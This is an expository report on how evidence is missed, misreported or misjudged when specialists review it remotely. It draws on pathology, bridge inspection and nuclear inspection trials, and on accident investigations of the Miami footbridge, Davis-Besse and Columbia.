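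Abdirad and colleagues think the rate was low partly because the cases were difficult, and that poor choice of images may also have contributed. Consultants complained about the selection or resolution of the images more often in cases that remained undiagnosed, though over 90% of them gave no opinion on image quality. The consultants also did worse with samples of loose cells, which a pathologist normally has to search thoroughly because the few abnormal cells could be anywhere on the slide.

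Sending more images did not significantly improve the chance of a diagnosis. The staff may have sent more images of the hardest cases, which would hide any benefit. Extra images also help little if the person choosing them overlooks the same area each time.

Abdirad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy ranged from 68% to 95% with still images and from 95% to 100% with live images, where the remote pathologist controls the microscope. They name the choice of image area as the main reason for low accuracy with still images. The studies used different cases and equipment, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a gap is consistent with the results from Rwanda, where pathologists often asked for the whole slide.

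### Searching the whole slide

A whole-slide scan removes the sender's choice of images, but the pathologist then has to find the important area. *A Systematic Analysis of Discordant Diagnoses in Digital Pathology* (Williams, DaCosta and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 23 studies with 8,069 comparisons between a diagnosis from a scan and one from the glass slide. The two diagnoses differed in 335 cases (4%), and the one from the glass slide was preferred in 286 of these.

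In 32 of the 335 disagreements, the pathologist reading the scan missed a small object, such as a patch of inflammation, a few bacteria or a tiny tumour deposit in a lymph node. In seven others, the pathologist reading the glass slide missed a small object that the one reading the scan found. These counts come from the review's table; its text gives slightly different ones. Five of the 39 misses could have caused moderate or serious harm.

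The evidence was on the slide, so these were mostly judgment errors. With still images, many of the same objects might have been missed during collection, because a technician who doesn't recognise a tumour deposit has no reason to photograph it. The 32 misses seem few, at 0.4% of all comparisons. However, both pathologists had the entire slide, so the comparison shows only how much harder it is to search on a screen than under a microscope, not how much removing the sender's selection helps. As in the radiology audits, the comparison didn't count anything that both readers missed.

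Many pathologists in the studies found the scanned slides cumbersome to move around. Williams and colleagues suggest training them in how to search, and adding warning lights to the software for slides or regions they haven't viewed. For lymph nodes, where a missed deposit matters a great deal, they suggest also checking the glass slide, at least when a hospital first switches to scans.

A scan of the whole slide can also lack details that are visible on the glass. About a third of the disagreements concerned dysplasia, abnormal growth that can precede cancer. Pathologists recognise it partly from fine detail in the cell nuclei, which scans can blur. In two other cases, the pathologists couldn't see the texture of amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit, on the screen. They would normally have recognised the texture and put the slide under polarised light to confirm it, but the scan gave them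 no reason to fetch the glass.

### Showing what the scan left out

To save time and storage, many scanners record only the parts of a slide that contain tissue. The scanner first takes a quick, low-resolution picture of the entire slide, then software or an operator marks the areas to scan in detail. The software can miss a small, pale fragment, and an operator can leave a piece of tissue outside the marked area. The detailed scan may still look complete, and a pathologist who sees only that scan could report a biopsy as clear when the cancer is in the missing piece.

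If the software displays the low-resolution picture, called the *macro image*, next to the scan, the pathologist can spot tissue outside the box and ask for another scan. Viewing software often shows a thumbnail instead, which looks similar but is a reduced copy of the scan. A thumbnail helps the pathologist navigate, as Williams and colleagues recommend, but any tissue missing from the scan is missing from the thumbnail too. For the same reason, a judge who receives files selected by an AI model would need a separately made list of all the available files to notice an omission.

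A tiny piece of tissue can look like dirt in a low-resolution macro image, and no macro image shows tissue that was left off the slide. The laboratory's notes can help reveal missing tissue, for example when they record two cores of prostate tissue and the pathologist sees only one.

### Recording along a fixed path

Ultrasound has the same weakness as photography, because the operator usually moves the probe until a useful view appears and then saves it. A *fixed-path sweep* removes this choice. The operator starts at a landmark they can feel, such as a pregnant woman's pubic bone, and records video while moving the probe steadily along a set line, then repeats this along the next line. Someone with minimal training can learn the path without learning to recognise what is on the screen. A distant specialist or a computer program then interprets the recording.

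A fixed path can still leave gaps in the evidence, but they are more predictable. If the path doesn't reach part of an organ, it will usually miss that part in every patient, and its designers can discover this by testing it against full examinations. However, the operator can't stop at something odd and try a better angle. Sweeps should therefore work better for questions about large structures, such as whether a baby is lying head down, than for finding a small heart defect, and accuracy on one question is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

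Skin clinics could use a similar rule. Tejasvi and colleagues suggest that referring doctors examine patients from the waist up, photograph them that way, or both. All six melanomas missing from their clinic's photographs were on the back, chest or abdomen, so a standard set of waist-up photographs would probably have included them. Tejasvi and colleagues did not test whether a dermatologist could have recognised the melanomas in photographs taken from that far away.

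## Trials and records of remote engineering inspection

A skin clinic testing remote diagnosis can check the result against a biopsy or a full examination. Bridge engineers often have only another inspector's opinion for comparison, and inspectors who examine the same steel up close often disagree. A fair test of remote inspection therefore needs independently confirmed defects and a measure of how well hands-on inspectors find them.

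### How much hands-on inspectors disagree

In the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 US state agencies inspected the same test bridges. In routine inspections, they rated the deck, the superstructure that carries it and the substructure below on the national scale, which runs from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). On average, each part received between four and five different ratings. Since each part has only one correct rating, at least 48% of the ratings must have been wrong.

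About 68% of ratings fell within one point of the average. With that spread, two inspectors picked at random would give the same rating about 27% of the time. An engineer working from photographs who matched the on-site inspector 27% of the time would therefore agree with that inspector about as often as a second on-site inspector would.

The inspectors did much worse at finding small cracks. In one in-depth task, they used a lift to examine a steel bridge with seven crack indications in its welds. They had 304 chances in total to report an indication and did so 12 times (3.9%). They reported defective bolts about a quarter of the time. According to *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, the inspectors who found weld cracks got closer to the welds, varied their viewing angle more, were more likely to use a flashlight and were less afraid of heights. Even an inspector at the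 bridge can therefore make a collection error by not looking at a weld closely enough to see a crack.

For one routine task, the inspectors also had a camera. At least half of them photographed the damaged joints, the damaged parapet, the whole bridge from the side and the approach to it. Fewer than half took any other particular picture. The differences between their photographs had no apparent effect on their own ratings, because they had seen the bridge. But an engineer rating the bridge from the photographs would have received different evidence depending on which inspector took them.

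### Bridges seen by drone

Few trials directly compare remote and hands-on bridge inspection. One is *Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks* (Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), in which four inspectors used a drone to examine full-size bridge specimens with known fatigue cracks, which form under repeated loading. Another 19 inspectors judged the videos at a desk. The researchers compared both groups with 30 hands-on inspections of the same specimens. Crack detection was comparable, but the hands-on inspections were more accurate, perhaps because people judging from video more often mistook something else for a crack.

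The hands-on inspections come from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, in which Campbell found large differences between inspectors, so matching their detection rate is a modest achievement. The trial is also better evidence about desk reviewers than about drone pilots, because only four people gathered the footage. If one of them flew past a joint without filming it, no desk reviewer of that video could find a crack there.

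Other drone studies often test whether a camera can show a defect that somebody already knows about. For the National Academies' *Uncrewed Aerial Systems Applications for Bridge Inspections* (2024), researchers flew two drones around 22 structures and reviewed the recordings. The smaller drone showed most corrosion and distortion in steel. But at one bridge, known fatigue cracks that an earlier inspector hadn't marked were hard to see in its recordings. A reviewer who can see an inspector's marks is relying partly on the earlier hands-on inspection, so spotting marked cracks is weak evidence that the drone could find new ones.

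The smaller drone had to fly within about 1.5 metres of steel to show a hairline crack. The larger one could show one from about 6 metres with a zoom lens, but it was too big to fly between the girders. The most practical route for the smaller drone is just below the girders with the camera pointing up, but this leaves the top of each girder's bottom flange out of view. The gap is predictable, like those of a fixed-path ultrasound sweep, and the pilot can fill it with short flights up between the girders.

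The National Academies also describe a proposed standard test for drones and pilots, which uses an obstacle course containing typical defects. Connor, an engineer at Purdue University who worked on the test, advises bridge owners not to use technology that nobody has tested this way.

### Finding cracks with a reactor camera

The parts inside a nuclear reactor are under water and highly radioactive, so inspectors lower a camera on ropes or poles and look for cracks on a screen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Study of Remote Visual Methods to Detect Cracking in Reactor Components* (2007) describes a small laboratory test of this method. Four inspectors searched 30 areas of submerged steel, 17 with a crack and 13 without.

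Cracks wider than 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) were relatively easy to find, and those narrower than 20 micrometres were extremely difficult. Between these widths, detection was good with good lighting and a stationary camera, but very poor when the inspector scanned quickly. Many types of crack in nuclear plants have a median width of 16 to 30 micrometres, so a large share of them are near the limit of what the cameras can show.

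To study lighting, one inspector rated how well a camera showed cracks of different widths on polished, scratched and untreated steel:

| Lighting | Good or excellent view | Poor view |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse light along the camera's line of sight | 70% | 7% |
| Diffuse ring around the lens | 40% | 43% |
| Spotlight parallel to the crack | 53% | 41% |
| Spotlight at right angles to the crack | 25% | 56% |

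These are one person's opinions, but the images show how large the effect can be. Two badly placed spotlights hid a crack 125 micrometres wide. Under another spotlight, a 12-micrometre crack was exactly as bright as the metal around it, while harmless scratches stood out. Moving the camera fast also blurs the image severely. Either mistake causes a collection error, because the recording won't show the crack to anyone who watches it later.

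Operators checked before and after an inspection that the camera could show a wire 12 micrometres thick. A camera that passes this check can still miss a much wider crack because of glare or because it scans too fast. Industry guidelines at the time set no limit on scanning speed.

### What the inspection teams missed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination* (2018) reports larger trials with professional inspection teams. The organisers made welded plates with cracks of known size and position, put them under water and asked the teams to find the cracks by camera. The two main rounds had five teams each:

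| | First round, steel plates | Second round, steel plates |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found, average team | 58% | 77% |
| Cracks found, worst and best team | 15% and 78% | 72% and 85% |
| Harmless surface marks called cracks, average team | 9% | 10% |
| False calls per metre of clean metal, average team | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The organisers never learned why one team found only 15% of the cracks in the first round. For the second round they provided more practice plates, allowed extra lighting and added a second analyst. But they also stopped counting very small cracks and many cracks along weld edges, which they considered unrealistic. Some of the improvement may have come from this easier test.

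In the second round, the teams found 80% of cracks about 25 micrometres wide and 90% of those about 30 micrometres wide. A crack's length mattered less than its width. In the first round, all five teams missed two very long cracks that ran along the edge of a weld. In the second, the teams found an average of 60% of cracks on a weld edge and 83% of similarly oriented cracks elsewhere. (The published table gives 69% for weld edges, which doesn't fit the figures for the individual teams.) Real inspections may go worse, because the trials used flat plates, clean water and a motorised frame that moved the camera steadily.

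When the organisers checked the recordings, they could see many of the cracks that the teams had missed. In several cases a team had looked at the crack from different angles, changed the lighting and decided that it wasn't a crack. These were judgment errors, and a better camera might not have prevented them. However, the organisers didn't count how many of the misses were judgment errors, and they already knew where each crack was.

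The trials also revealed handover errors. In the first round, teams wrote down the wrong coordinates for 28 of the defects they reported. The average error rate was about 3%, but one team gave the wrong position for more than half of the cracks in a set of ceramic plates. The organisers corrected these mistakes before scoring, so the detection rates don't reflect them. They expected reviews during a real inspection to catch such errors. If the reviews missed one, a repair crew could go to the wrong place.

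Compressing the video can also remove detail before someone reviews the recording. In early tests, recordings looked less clear than the live picture, especially for surfaces with little texture. A later check with a standard resolution chart found no significant loss, but the chart was on clear glass, so the check couldn't show whether compression would blur a faint crack on a real surface.

### When a second analyst reviews the first

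In the second round, the first analyst on each team watched the live picture and marked possible cracks. The second analyst received the recording and the first analyst's verdicts. The second analyst could overrule these, add new marks and ask to look at a limited number of places again with the camera. The two could not discuss the case during this review. For the marks that received a final yes or no, the results were:

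| What was really there | First analyst said "crack" | Final verdict was "crack" |
|---|---|---|
| A crack | 279 | 279 |
| A scratch or other harmless mark | 24 | 16 |
| Clean metal | 29 | 18 |

Second analysts reduced false calls from 53 to 34. They accepted six real cracks that the first analysts had dismissed or left undecided, but wrongly rejected six others. The detection rate stayed at 77%, even though second analysts could also look for cracks that the first hadn't marked.

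Seeing the first analyst's verdicts may have drawn the reviewer's attention away from the rest of the recording. The first analysts may also have worked differently because they knew that someone would review their calls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that the results fit other studies in which using several inspectors improved reliability, but in this trial the improvement was only in false calls.

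### How analysts read steam generator tubes

Steam generator tube inspection separates the gatherer from the judge more completely and uses the second reader differently. In many nuclear plants, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils separate water outside them. A cracked tube can let radioactive water escape into the steam system, so plants inspect the tubes while the reactor is shut down.

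Inspectors use an *eddy-current probe*, which contains one or more coils carrying alternating current. The coil's changing magnetic field makes small currents circulate in the tube wall. A crack forces these currents to take a different path, which changes the electrical signal in the coil. The inspection typically goes as follows:

1. The site crew tests the probe on a sample tube with artificial defects of known depth.
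2. The crew pushes the probe through each tube and records the signal as it comes back at a steady speed.
3. The recordings go to two analysts, who may be in another city. Each reads them without seeing the other's results.
4. A further analyst, called the resolution analyst, compares the two sets of results and settles the differences.
5. The plant tests doubtful tubes again, often with a different probe, and plugs or repairs those with serious defects.

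Because the second analyst reads every tube afresh, they can catch cracks that the first one overlooked. But the resolution analyst can still reject a correct call, and if both analysts pass a cracked tube, the resolution analyst has no disagreement to review.

### The missed crack at Indian Point 2

On February 15, 2000, a steam generator tube failed at Indian Point 2, a nuclear plant north of New York City, while the reactor was at full power. The crack was at the top of a tight U-shaped bend. Consolidated Edison, which owned the plant, had inspected the tubes in 1997 and left this one in service.

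The regulator's special inspection found a lot of noise in the 1997 signals from several of the tight bends. Noise is unwanted signal that can come from deposits on the tube or from its shape, and here it made cracks harder to detect. Although the probe had passed through the right tube, this was a collection error because the recording didn't show the crack clearly.

Misreading may also have contributed. When specialists re-examined the 1997 recording after the failure, they could make out a signal from the crack. But they knew which tube had failed and where, like the radiologists in Littlefair and colleagues' study who had been told which lobe to search.

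The regulator also criticised Consolidated Edison for not responding to warnings. The 1997 inspection had found a crack at the top of another tube's bend, the first of its kind at the plant. Probes had also met obstructions in some tubes, a sign that the tubes had deformed. These findings made it more likely that other bends were cracked, and the noise made it more likely that the analysts had missed the cracks. The company could have collected better data from the remaining bends before restarting the reactor.

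The shares of the failure due to noise and to misreading can't be separated, because a faint signal is easier to misread. A fair test would mix the 1997 recording with recordings of sound tubes and give them to analysts who didn't know the outcome. If most flagged the cracked tube, the original analysts would bear more of the blame. If few did, better reading alone would probably not have prevented the failure.

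### What double reading can and cannot repair

Suppose 100 tubes are cracked, noise hides the crack in ten of them, and each analyst spots 90% of the rest. One analyst finds 81 cracked tubes. If the analysts' mistakes are unrelated and the resolution analyst keeps every correct call, two analysts find about 89. A third analyst would add less than one more, but clean recordings of the ten noisy tubes would let the original two find nearly all of the remaining cracks.

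Analysts often make the same mistakes, because a faint signal is hard for everyone to detect. In the reactor camera trials, five teams separately filmed and judged a weld, and all five missed the two long cracks at its edge. So collecting the evidence again may help little if the new crew uses the same method. After the failure at Indian Point 2, Consolidated Edison re-examined the tight bends with a higher-frequency probe that was less sensitive to the noise, and found more cracked tubes.

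Analysts can ask for better evidence only if they notice that the recording is poor, as the pathologists reading Rwandan cases did when they asked for the whole slide. For steam generator tubes, a plant can set a noise limit and require the crew to retest any tube whose signal is noisier than that, even if neither analyst has seen a crack.

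## Accident investigations of engineering judgments made at a distance

Accident investigators can use emails, interviews and meeting notes to reconstruct how contractors, owners, regulators and managers tried to agree on what a reported defect meant when some of them had never seen it. Inspection trials measure how often people miss defects that researchers planted, but they don't cover these later discussions. The investigators' reports on a Florida footbridge, an Ohio reactor and the space shuttle Columbia are detailed enough to show, at many points, whether the decision makers lacked evidence or misjudged what they had.

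### Cracks in a Florida footbridge

On March 15, 2018, an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The main official account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. The design team, from FIGG Bridge Engineers, worked in Tallahassee, at the other end of the state. For most of the three weeks before the collapse, FIGG judged the cracks in the bridge from photographs and messages, while the builder, MCM, and the inspection firm Bolton, Perez gathered the evidence on site.

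The first serious crack appeared at the north end, where a sloping concrete member met the deck, on February 24, when workers removed the temporary supports and heard a loud cracking noise. Bolton, Perez sent photographs four days later and asked for special attention to this crack, but marked it in the wrong place on the drawing. FIGG noticed the mistake and asked for a report that gave the cracks' widths and located them more clearly. Meanwhile, it answered from the photographs and said it expected MCM to seal the crack.

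On March 10, contractors moved the span onto its piers and loosened two steel rods that they had tightened inside the sloping member for the move. The cracks grew sharply. *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (Ayub, 2019), a report for the US workplace safety agency OSHA, quotes the crew's supervisor, who texted his boss that "it cracked like hell". FIGG's engineers had come for the move but left at about midday, before the crew finished loosening the rods.

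MCM emailed photographs to FIGG two days later and described some of the cracks as "rather large and/or of concern". FIGG replied the next morning, March 13, that it saw no safety issue. That afternoon it repeated this and recommended tightening the rods again.

It is unclear whether FIGG knew that the cracks were still growing. In its morning email, FIGG listed as a fact that they had not grown since March 10. Two MCM employees had seen them get larger by March 12 and saw further growth on March 14, but Ayub found that MCM never corrected the email. If FIGG had not heard about the growth in some other way, this was a handover error. FIGG told the NTSB that MCM had reported growth by telephone on the afternoon of March 13, and that this was why it wanted the rods tightened. But it told OSHA in an interview that the cracks had not changed between March 10 and March 14.

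The photographs of the cracks were better evidence than the written description. An internal FIGG email said that the cracks "grew slightly" after the crew loosened the rods, but NTSB investigators who looked at the photographs MCM had sent thought the cracks had grown significantly.

On the morning of March 15, FIGG's engineer of record, who was responsible for the design, examined the cracks himself from a lift. According to the minutes taken by Bolton, Perez at the meeting that followed, he said that the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs and that his calculations could not reproduce the damage. He still told the meeting that there was no safety concern. The minutes also record Bolton, Perez as saying that the cracks were getting longer every day, whereas FIGG's version mentions "only small changes".

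Much of the missing evidence had therefore reached the engineer before the bridge fell:

| What FIGG lacked before March 15 | Type of error | Did FIGG have it by the end of the meeting? |
|---|---|---|
| A direct view of the cracks after the crew loosened the rods | Collection | Yes |
| Confirmation that the cracks were still growing | Handover, but disputed | Yes, according to Bolton, Perez |
| An independent check of the joint's strength | Collection | No |

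The decisive failure was probably one of judgment, because the engineer's verdict stayed the same after he had seen the cracks. The NTSB says they were more than 40 times as wide as engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete. Nobody closed the road, although some of the cracks were at least three inches deep and Florida's rules generally treated a crack deeper than half an inch (13 millimetres) as structural.

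Distance may still have contributed. By the time the engineer saw the cracks, FIGG had told others at least three times that the cracks were not a safety issue, and a crew was already preparing to tighten the rods. Changing a judgment after publicly committing to it may be harder than making the right one at the start. The radiologists who got a patient's history only after viewing the X-ray also gained little from the history, though they had no reputation at stake.

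Tightening the rods made the damage worse. The rods ran along a member that sloped at about 32 degrees, so tightening them pressed the joint together, which helped, but also pushed it sideways with about 1.6 times as much force. Bolton, Perez learned of the plan only at the meeting. The firm asked for a written procedure and an independent review, but got neither before the work began. Its specialist inspector for such work was not on site. The bridge collapsed at about 1:46 p.m., just after the crew had tightened the rods.

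The people on site had both the evidence and the authority to act. Bolton, Perez and Associates, the university and the state transport department could together have closed the road. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that every organisation seemed to reason that if the engineer of record said the bridge was safe, it must be. The doubts of the people on site then counted for little, even though they had spent more time looking at the cracks than the engineer had.

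#### The check that left out the joint

An independent engineering firm, Louis Berger, had already reviewed the design at a distance, as Florida required. It originally bid $110,000 for a review that included the joints, then cut its fee to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven. It analysed the completed bridge but not the joints or the stages of construction, so it never checked the bridge in the state in which it collapsed.

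Louis Berger nevertheless signed certificates stating that it had carried out the independent review in accordance with the state's manual. Ayub thinks that FIGG knew what the review left out, but that the university and the state may not have known. Leaving the joint unchecked was a collection error, and the certificates added a handover error by hiding the omission. This was a case of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption, and it left the recipients unusually little to question.

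FIGG's own computer models also gave it reason to doubt its design. It designed the joint for a sliding force of 978,000 pounds, although another model gave 1,990,000. Both models represented the finished bridge, so the second should have given a similar or lower figure. The NTSB concluded that FIGG had disregarded reasonable results from its own models, and named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause of the collapse.

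FIGG disputes this. Construction Dive reports that FIGG's consultants blamed the failure to build the joint to the state's standards, which required the surface of the hardened concrete to be rough before workers poured the next section against it. The NTSB had already found that the joint would have been too weak even with a rough surface. The dispute matters for who should pay, but it matters less for the decision about the cracks, because a bridge cracking that badly needed closing whatever the cause.

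### The Davis-Besse reactor

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the company that supplied the evidence would have lost money if the regulator had ruled against it. Water containing boric acid cools the reactor, and tubes called nozzles pass through its steel lid, the *vessel head*. If a nozzle cracks, the acid can leak out and eat into the steel. After cracked nozzles were found at another plant in 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why waiting was safe.

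The inspection required shutting down the reactor, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. The two sides compromised on mid-February. In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that acid had eaten through the full thickness of the reactor head, almost 17 centimetres of steel. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the hole was the size of a pineapple, and only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the water. The lining was not designed to do this and had started to bulge.

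#### What the regulator received

FirstEnergy's staff had examined the head during earlier refuelling shutdowns, and the company cited those inspections when it argued that the reactor was safe. But boric acid deposits had covered part of the head, so the inspections could not show that every nozzle underneath was sound. In January 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running past the deadline.

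The incomplete inspections were a collection error, and the false account of them was a handover error. A regulator can protect itself by being suspicious of what an interested party leaves out, as the theory of disclosure suggests, but not if the party can fill the gap with a false statement that nobody checks.

During the 2000 refuelling shutdown, one of the NRC's own inspectors at the plant saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. Inspectors also knew that boric acid was clogging the plant's air monitors. According to the GAO, they didn't realise how serious these signs could be, so they did not fully pass them on to colleagues who might have recognised their importance.

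FirstEnergy had similar trouble connecting the signs. Its staff cleaned the reactor building's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years when no cleaning had been needed. They thought the deposits were reddish-brown because of corrosion in the coolers themselves. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the company as saying it had recognised all the problems but not their "collective significance".

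It is hard to say whether a fuller handover from the inspectors would have changed anything. NRC officials told the GAO that the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern. But according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), an agency official said that the NRC would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. The staff had based their decision solely on the risk from cracked nozzles, so corrosion of the head was in effect an incidental finding.

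Earlier judgments had also reduced the evidence available for later ones. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer in the years when the hole was probably growing, and therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* describes a similar judgment in 1993, when the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that serious corrosion of a vessel head was unlikely because somebody would detect the leak first. Describing the process as collection, then handover, then judgment leaves out this effect of judgments on later collection.

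#### Whether the NRC misjudged the evidence it had

*Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, an NIRS paper critical of the NRC, recounts that NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant by December 31, 2001. The staff then decided they had enough information to justify running it until February 16. The NRC's estimate of the risk was above the level it generally accepted. The GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low. No one had calculated its uncertainty, which the consultants thought was large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.

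This looks like a judgment error, since the NRC had reason to order a shutdown even without knowing about the hole. The GAO said it could not tell whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had used guidance written for a different kind of decision, kept few records of how it applied that guidance, and given no rationale for more than a year. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the audit did not describe its actions in a balanced way.

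According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, found that the staff had allowed the delay largely because they were concerned about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, replied for the commissioners that one of Bell's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". If Bell was right, the staff judging FirstEnergy's evidence had begun to share the company's interest in the decision, and better evidence might not have been enough to fix the problem.

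The NRC was more willing to accept criticism of its earlier oversight. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) refers to a memorandum in which a senior NRC manager described the agency's work during the 2000 shutdown as evidence of "an institutional failure".

The speed at which the hole grew is also disputed. In 2007, the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had commissioned a new analysis for an insurance dispute. The consultants concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, much faster than the company had said in its earlier report. If they were right, a perfect inspection in 2000 might have found no hole, and the decision to delay the shutdown would matter more than the earlier inspections. But FirstEnergy again had an interest in the answer, because damage built up over years would presumably look more like its own fault.

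### The foam strike on Columbia

Nobody saw the damage that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia. About 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam more than half a metre long broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at over 640 kilometres an hour, according to NASA (2011). When Columbia returned through the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in the carbon panels that formed its front edge and protected it from heat. The shuttle broke apart, and all seven astronauts died.

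The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* recounts that analysts noticed the strike on launch film the day after launch. Of the three camera sites positioned to record the impact, one lost track of the shuttle, another had an out-of-focus lens and the third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts could tell that something large had hit the wing, but not what damage it had done. Because of this collection error, they wanted new pictures from military satellites or telescopes.

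#### Three requests for pictures

Engineers made three requests, each by a different route, for pictures of the wing in orbit. The head of the film analysts asked a shuttle manager in Florida on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, two members of the team assessing the strike made separate requests, one through a manager responsible for shuttle systems and the other through NASA's engineering department. Defense Department staff had begun to respond when Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, stopped the effort on the seventh day.

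Ham had asked other managers whether anybody had a "requirement" for the pictures and found nobody who did. The engineers wanted them but had not gone through the mission's formal channels. The Board concluded that managers therefore saw the request as a technical wish rather than an urgent need. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger, without the pictures that could have served as evidence.

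The missing pictures were also a collection error, caused by a handover error and a judgment error. The urgency of the request was not passed on to Ham, and she and other managers already believed that foam was mainly a maintenance problem, since shuttles had lost foam before and landed safely. Investigators would blame the cameras if they counted only the first missing step, but would put more weight on the managers if they considered who could still have corrected the problem.

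#### From the engineers' analysis to the managers' verdict

Without pictures, the engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which was based on tests with small pieces of debris. One of their slides listed the test pieces at 3 cubic inches and the section of foam that might have come off at 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times as large. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this result because the model usually overestimated damage from small debris.

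The engineers had even less evidence about the carbon edge. Earlier tests suggested that ice striking it at more than 15 degrees would break through. The team judged that foam, being less dense, might not break through at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody did any further analysis. The engineers therefore made the first misjudgments, before the managers heard the results.

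The slide that gave the volumes had a heading about the test data indicating "conservatism", meaning that the model erred on the side of caution, but the comparison that undermined this reassurance was near the bottom. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reproduces an analysis of the slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of data, to show how condensing engineering work can hide its weaknesses.

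On January 24, the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support, and he gave Ham's team a short spoken summary. He said that there was a lot of uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. But he did not say that Crater was being used far outside its tested range, and he described it as the official tool for the job. He concluded that the analysis showed a risk of significant tile damage but not of a burn-through.

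Ham asked whether this meant no catastrophic damage, and McCormack said they had seen no safety issue so far. She then summarized this for the meeting as no safety issue and nothing to do differently on this flight, leaving out his "so far" and the uncertainty he had just mentioned. The failure to pass on the model's limits was a handover error. But there was also a judgment error, because a manager who heard that the size, location and angle of the strike were all uncertain had enough information to ask how anyone could rule out serious damage.

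Pictures might not have saved the crew. Before the Board finished its work, its chairman, Harold Gehman, said that nobody knew whether they would have changed the outcome, as Furniss reported. The Board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been challenging but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early in the flight. Pictures from a distance also might not have revealed the hole. In July 2003, the Board's investigators fired a piece of foam at a carbon panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across. The test showed that foam could cause such damage, but it didn't show whether a satellite would have seen it.

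### What accident reports can't show

Investigators studied these cases because they ended badly or nearly did. Nobody has a comparable record of the thousands of cracks that engineers judged correctly from photographs, or of the shuttle flights in which managers heard a vague summary and nothing went wrong. Gehman made a similar point when he presented the Columbia findings. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes him as saying that a report on all the good things NASA does would be thicker.

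Without data on projects that turned out well, a warning sign can look more predictive than it is. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 projects fail, and that engineers received worrying photographs in nine of those ten. If they also received worrying photographs in 5% of the projects that turned out well, there would be about 500 false warnings, and fewer than one in 50 warnings would precede a failure. An accident report on any of the nine would accurately describe a clear warning that somebody ignored, but it wouldn't help an engineer distinguish those nine warnings from the 500 false ones.

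Davis-Besse comes closest to having a comparison group, because the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors the same question. Nuclear Engineering International reported that none of the other reactors appeared to be heading for corrosion as severe. This suggests that relying on operators' accounts did not usually end in near-disaster. It doesn't show that the accounts were accurate, since an operator can inspect badly and still have a sound reactor.

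Hindsight is also a problem, as it was for the specialists who re-examined the Indian Point 2 recording. The best protection is evidence from before the outcome was known. For example, Florida's rule about deep cracks was already in force, NRC staff drafted their shutdown order before anyone had found the hole, and shuttle engineers asked for pictures while Columbia was still in orbit. Criticisms based on these facts are stronger than the claim that somebody should have seen the pattern in scattered signs.

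Investigators also differ in what they look for. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the accident was unlikely to be a random event, and treated management practices as just as important a cause as the foam. So it examined meetings and budgets that a narrower inquiry would have ignored, but this approach may also have made organisational explanations easier to find. The GAO studied the NRC's part in the Davis-Besse case but not FirstEnergy's, because other investigations of the company were still under way. Its audit therefore covers the mistakes of the NRC, which judged the evidence, in much more detail than those of FirstEnergy, which gathered it.

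Two official reports that agree may not be independent. The NTSB removed OSHA from its bridge investigation because OSHA's published report contained large portions of unpublished NTSB material, so the two reports' agreement about FIGG is weaker confirmation than it seems. OSHA also had to amend its report, partly to withdraw an inaccurate complaint that Louis Berger had not cooperated.

The surviving records probably make some errors easier to find than others. Investigators can often prove a handover error by comparing an email that leaves out a fact with one that includes it. When nobody collected the evidence, there is no such record, and investigators learn of the gap only if the damage reveals it. At Davis-Besse, workers found the hole by chance while repairing a nozzle, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. These cases can therefore show how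 each kind of error happens, but not how common it is. To measure that, researchers would have to draw a random sample of remote reviews, including those that seemed to go well, and send someone to inspect each structure again.

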